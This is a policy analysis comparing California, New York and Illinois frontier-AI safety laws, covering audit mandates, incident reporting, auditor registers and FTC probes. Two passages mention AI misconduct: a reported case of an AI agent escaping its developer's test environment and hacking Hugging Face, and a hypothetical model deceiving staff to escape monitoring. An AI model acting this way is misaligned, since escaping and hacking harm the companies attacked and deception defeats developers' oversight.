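The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could test developers' safety claims without relying on SB 53. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*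 (2026).

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it doesn't have to show that a company broke its own framework. It can also examine advertisements or blog posts unrelated to catastrophic risk. But a vague promise may be as hard to challenge under federal law as under SB 53, because the agency must still show that it misled people.

The inquiry is not evidence that either company lied. If the FTC publishes its findings, they could provide one of the first official comparisons of frontier developers' statements about safety with their internal records. The FTC could also close the inquiry without publishing those records.

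### The first report from Cal OES

Cal OES must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, which limits what readers can learn from it in an industry with so few large developers. For example, a total of three incidents might not show whether they all happened at one company.

The total may also be misleadingly low because the law defines an incident narrowly. The attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI agent broke out of its developer's test environment and hacked the company, might not count. Nobody appears to have been physically injured, so the attack would have to qualify as a model deceiving its developer, and escaping through a software vulnerability is not obviously deception. Cal OES could therefore report no critical safety incidents for the year of the attack.

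## How New York and Illinois compare, and California's later bills on auditors

New York and Illinois modeled much of their frontier AI laws on SB 53, including its threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test. New York's legislature considered requiring a yearly outside audit but dropped the requirement before passing its law, while Illinois's law requires one starting in 2028. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but it still doesn't require any developer to hire one.

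### The audit in New York's first draft

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. The first print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor's report was to have the same four parts as the one in SB 1047, so the drafters probably borrowed the clause from that bill, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

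New York would have given auditors much less time to prepare. The act, including its audit requirement, would have taken effect 90 days after it became law. Auditors would have had to follow "best practices", but the bill did not name any, and no agency would have written rules for them.

The penalties were harsher than SB 1047's in that they did not depend on harm. The Attorney General could have sought up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a later violation. A developer that had spent $200 million could have owed $10 million for skipping its first audit.

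A letter from opponents, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, singled out the audits as a barrier to entry that would fall hardest on new developers. This objection is weak because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The letter also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but the March print required no such approval.

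### When the audit left the bill

Accounts disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act still required audits when it passed in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the bill's requirements. The California committee that added an audit requirement to SB 53 that July also believed New York had just passed one, and cited a version of the New York bill called print A.

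According to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *S 6953*, print A appeared on 3 June, print B replaced it on 9 June, and the Senate passed the bill on 12 June. Print B of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains no audit clause, so the legislature did not pass an audit requirement. If the California committee read print A correctly, the bill included an audit requirement until the last revision, three days before the Senate voted.

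Print B still mentions third parties, which may have added to the confusion. It required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also required a developer's safety protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, although the act no longer imposed any requirements on third parties.

The same revisions removed the March version's whistleblower protections, which had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical harms. The bill remained stricter than SB 53 in other respects. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Without an auditor, the state would have had to determine for itself whether a model's risks were unreasonable.

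### How the governor's amendments changed the law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, the date of the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She and legislators had already agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes came in a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites a newly signed law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, exactly a year after Gounardes introduced the original bill.

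The amendment replaced the entire December text with one much closer to SB 53. The New York Assembly's version, *A. 9449*, drops the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's two clauses on outside evaluators, one about the framework and one about the transparency report, are nearly the same as California's. New York does not define "third-party evaluator" either, and a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

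New York requires developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each topic, while SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach. California's legislators deleted a similar phrase, "in specific detail", from SB 53 before passing it. A company that writes only "we engage external experts where appropriate" therefore has a weaker defense in New York than in California.

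This could also help California. A company will probably prefer to publish one framework for every state, and SB 53 requires it to comply with whatever it promises there. If New York's rule leads a developer to promise its evaluators 20 business days, California's Attorney General can sue if it gives them only ten. A company could avoid that risk by writing a separate document for New York, but it would have to explain to customers and journalists why its safety rules differed between the two states.

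Unlike California's law, New York's amended act contains no protection for whistleblowers, though other New York laws may protect some of the same people.

### What New York's new office can do

The amended act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. Cal OES, by contrast, has no broad power to make rules under SB 53.

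From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. It does not cover safety testing. The developer must renew it every two years, and the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

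Large developers must also pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs. This is a sensible way to fund expert staff, and it avoids the unfunded costs that California's Department of Justice raised as a concern about SB 53.

New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose staff find strong evidence on a Monday morning that a model has deceived them to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer must report the incident to New York by Thursday morning, even if it is still investigating.

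Faster reporting helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. New York uses the same narrow definition of a reportable incident as California, so the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified in either state.

New York's office can do more than Cal OES with the confidential summaries of risks from internal models. It may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, so a government lawyer investigating a developer's public claims could see what the developer privately told the state. SB 53 does not list these summaries among the reports that Cal OES may share. The public can't see them in either state.

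### Whether the office could require outside assessments

The act lets the office adopt rules to implement it "as needed" and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include reporting what happened after an incident and delivering frameworks to the office.

The office probably could not use this power to require audits. A rule implementing the act has to build on one of the act's duties, and the act only requires developers to describe and summarize outside assessments. The additional requirements are about providing information, not hiring an auditor to produce it. A developer challenging an audit rule could also point out that the legislature removed an audit clause from the bill in 2025.

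The office could answer that the list of examples is not exhaustive, and that it can't tell whether developers are complying with their frameworks unless someone checks. But this argument would let the office add almost any duty that made enforcement easier, and a court might doubt that legislators meant the words "reporting or publication" to give it so much power.

The office has a much better case for requiring more disclosure about assessments that do take place. It could require developers to report how long each evaluator had, what it could see, who paid it and whether it could publish its findings. California's legislators removed most of these items from SB 53 in September 2025. The office could also ask a developer that used no evaluators to explain why.

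A rule like this would also inform readers outside New York, because companies are unlikely to publish a different system card for each state. Complying would take developers fairly little work, since they already have the contracts and dates. The rule may also produce better information about outside testing sooner than another California bill would.

### Gounardes's second attempt

Gounardes did not wait for the office. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, he introduced a bill to require yearly outside checks. The New York State Legislature's *S. 10373* (2026) calls the people who perform them "third party verifiers". They would examine four things:

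- whether the developer had complied with its framework;
- where the framework was too unclear for anyone to judge compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or officials about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings.

The last two would make this a check on disclosure. Suppose a system card reports that an outside firm tested a model's safeguards, but the developer changed the safeguards after the test. A verifier who found this in the records would have to consider whether the statement was inconsistent with the evidence. California's abandoned 2030 audit would have compared a developer's conduct only with the developer's own protocol.

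The bill would let developers choose any firm as their verifier until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could hire only firms that the Department of Financial Services had accredited. The department could restrict a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time, and it would decide how much access verifiers needed. Developers would still select and pay the firm, but they could not make payment depend on the result.

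The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report. This would make it harder for a company to describe a critical report as a success. The full report would be exempt from public records requests, but the office and the Attorney General could read it without redactions.

New York had not enacted this proposal when Illinois passed its law in July.

### Illinois's audit mandate

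Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish and follow a framework begin a year later.

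A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

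The two law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Morrison Foerster writes that the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, while Levi and colleagues write that the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. For example, if a developer follows its framework but reports a serious incident two weeks late, the late report might fall outside the audit under Morrison Foerster's narrower reading. Under either reading, the auditor would check whether the developer used outside evaluators as it promised in its framework.

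The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied and explain any deviations. The report, which the lead auditor must sign, also covers the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

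This is much more public than the audit that California considered in July 2025, which would have given the Attorney General a confidential summary. An Illinois reader will be able to see which company failed and how it failed, unless the developer has redacted how.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, an arrangement that produced many false audits in Gujarat.

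The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Levi and colleagues count failing to have the audit performed as a violation. A developer that skipped its audit would therefore face a maximum penalty, for a first violation, of ten times the $100,000 that California proposed in July 2025 for knowing violations that endangered nobody. The larger penalty may still be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it is more likely than California's to exceed the cost of an audit.

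### Whether competent auditors exist

Trade groups objected to the Illinois mandate, arguing that no credible market for frontier AI audits exists. The Business Software Alliance had made much the same objection to California's audit clause in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

The California committee replied in 2025 that firms won't train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Illinois leaves about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, only slightly more than SB 1047 would have allowed and far less than the four years in California's 2025 proposal.

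The number of auditors may not be the main problem. If ten large developers each needed a team of eight for three months, the audits would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist testing organizations employ a few hundred people, and accounting and law firms could supply others for the parts of the audit that concern records and management.

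Independence seems harder to arrange. The organizations that best understand frontier models often test them for the same developers that would need audits. A firm that tested a developer's model for biological weapons risks and later audited the developer's use of outside evaluators would be judging its own work. If Illinois excluded every firm with a testing contract, developers would have fewer experienced auditors, but if it allowed them all, readers would have to rely on each report's conflicts section to judge the auditor's independence.

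A lack of agreed standards matters less for a compliance audit than for a test of a model's capabilities, although Illinois auditors will still have to decide whether a developer has "substantially" complied.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so a mandate would burden them less than it would a competitor that did neither. Their support therefore does not show that the audits will be demanding, but it weakens the claim that audits are unworkable, since these two companies would be among the first to undergo them.

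### What Illinois audits could reveal about California's disclosures

The Illinois audits will cover many of the same companies as SB 53, because both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. If a company publishes one framework for both states, an Illinois auditor who checks whether the company follows it will also be checking compliance with a duty under California law.

For example, a company's framework might promise an outside evaluator 20 business days with each new model. The Illinois auditor reads the contract and access records, finds that the evaluator had only 12 days, and reports a deviation. California's Attorney General, who might never have known about the deviation without the audit, could read the published report and sue under SB 53. The report would also weaken the company's good-faith defense if the company kept telling Californians that it followed its framework.

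The audits will still leave much of California's disclosure unchecked, because an auditor can't find a breach of a commitment the company never made. California's 2025 clause would have required the auditor to identify vague passages in the framework, as would Gounardes's second bill, but neither law firm's account of the Illinois report mentions such a requirement.

Yearly audits could also give companies another reason to promise less. New York's requirement to describe the use of third parties "in detail" could limit this if the state's new office enforces it strictly.

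A company could also publish a shorter framework for Illinois than for California, but this seems unlikely to save much, because both would have to cover nearly the same subjects and any difference would attract attention. Redactions are probably a greater concern. If a developer redacted the dates of a test for security reasons, California's officials would have only the auditor's general conclusion, although they could seek the full report in a lawsuit.

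Finally, the first audits need not begin until 2028, so some reports may not appear until 2029. Until then, nobody will routinely compare what developers publish under SB 53 with their internal records.

### SB 813 and voluntary verification

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns the auditors rather than the companies they examine. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Senate approved the last amendments 37–0 on 30 August 2026, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

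The agency will decide what applicants must show about their staff, methods and independence, and when to suspend or end a designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

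The law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California.

Earlier versions gave the state a larger role. As of January 2026, the bill would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have published two levels of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one for emerging best practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law drops the commission and the two levels. It directs the agency to consider existing standards when choosing IVOs, so developers and their critics may still disagree about what counts as a good result.

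The law also limits how much an audit protects a company in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence, but the injured person can still win. This avoids the main danger of a safe harbor for developers, that a lenient audit could protect a careless company, but it also gives developers a fairly weak reason to pay for an audit.

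Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says SB 813 codifies one of the main recommendations of the governor's working group, but this is only partly right. The group called for more outside evaluation, but an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, which makes it a second party in the group's terms. The law also does nothing for the independent researchers whom the group most clearly wanted to protect.

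Illinois's audit requirement may make SB 813 more useful. A company that must hire an auditor there might choose one that California has designated, since the designation would help address the complaint that nobody can recognize a competent firm. SB 813 also requires the agency to reduce duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits that companies commissioned to meet similar requirements.

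### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 took longer to pass. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee added the audit to SB 53 in July 2025, wrote the bill. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025). Legislators seem to have removed the audit from SB 53 within a few days of that decision, though the timing may be a coincidence. The legislature revived AB 1405 in 2026, and Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813.

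The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Designation under SB 813, by contrast, is optional.

A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. The change matters to frontier developers because SB 53 requires no audits, but it does require developers to follow their frameworks. If OpenAI voluntarily hired a firm in 2029 to check whether it had followed its framework, the firm would probably have to register. A laboratory that only tested whether a model could design a pathogen probably would not, because it would be testing the model's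 abilities rather than the company's controls.

The rules on independence are more detailed than those the law firms describe for Illinois:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although a reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safeguard that it designed for the developer.
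- It may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer within the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer while it lasts.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an individual start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is finished, which gives someone who hopes for that job a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy these rules by following their own professional standards instead.

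The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the evidence or access. This would reveal a test that lasted only four days or a document that the developer withheld. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either to publish it. The law protects an audit firm's employees who report that the firm is breaking the rules for auditors, but not an auditor who wants to warn the state about a dangerous model.

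Registration could be expensive for auditors. In 2025, the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The agency may charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If fees covered a cost of $5 million a year, 500 auditors would pay $10,000 each, but 50 would pay $100,000 each. The higher fee could discourage small specialist firms, which may understand frontier models best. The final law differs from the version used for this estimate, so the actual cost could be lower.

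It is unclear whether California's register will apply to audits for Illinois. A San Francisco firm that checks a developer's framework for Illinois will examine controls the developer also needs under SB 53. But AB 1405 must not impede or delay audits under any other statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". Illinois's requirement begins a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors, so this protection may cover Illinois audits. The agency could settle the question in regulations before 2029.

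The two California laws address the shortage of recognized auditors but create little demand for them. Illinois has created that demand, but neither Morrison Foerster nor Levi and colleagues describe a state register or license for auditors there. If California's rules become the accepted standard, developers may follow them when choosing auditors for Illinois, even where the law doesn't require it.

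### The three states' laws

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Framework on the use of third parties | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles it | Describes the developer's approach |
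| Transparency report on outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement, in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State body that receives reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
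| Registration and fees for large developers | None | Renewal every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Yearly renewal, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Some employees | None | Some employees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

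The federal government may try to displace all three laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws possible prime targets. The administration's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for overriding state laws that regulate AI development. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike the laws down or Congress would have to override them. Illinois's audits probably face the most political risk because they impose the heaviest duty, and Levi and colleagues note that the state enacted them despite the administration's strong opposition. All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, but according to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will accept a federal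 substitute only if it also requires independent audits. That condition would not protect the audits if Congress overrode the state law entirely. Newsom has also asked for federal rules, but he called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's two auditor bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).
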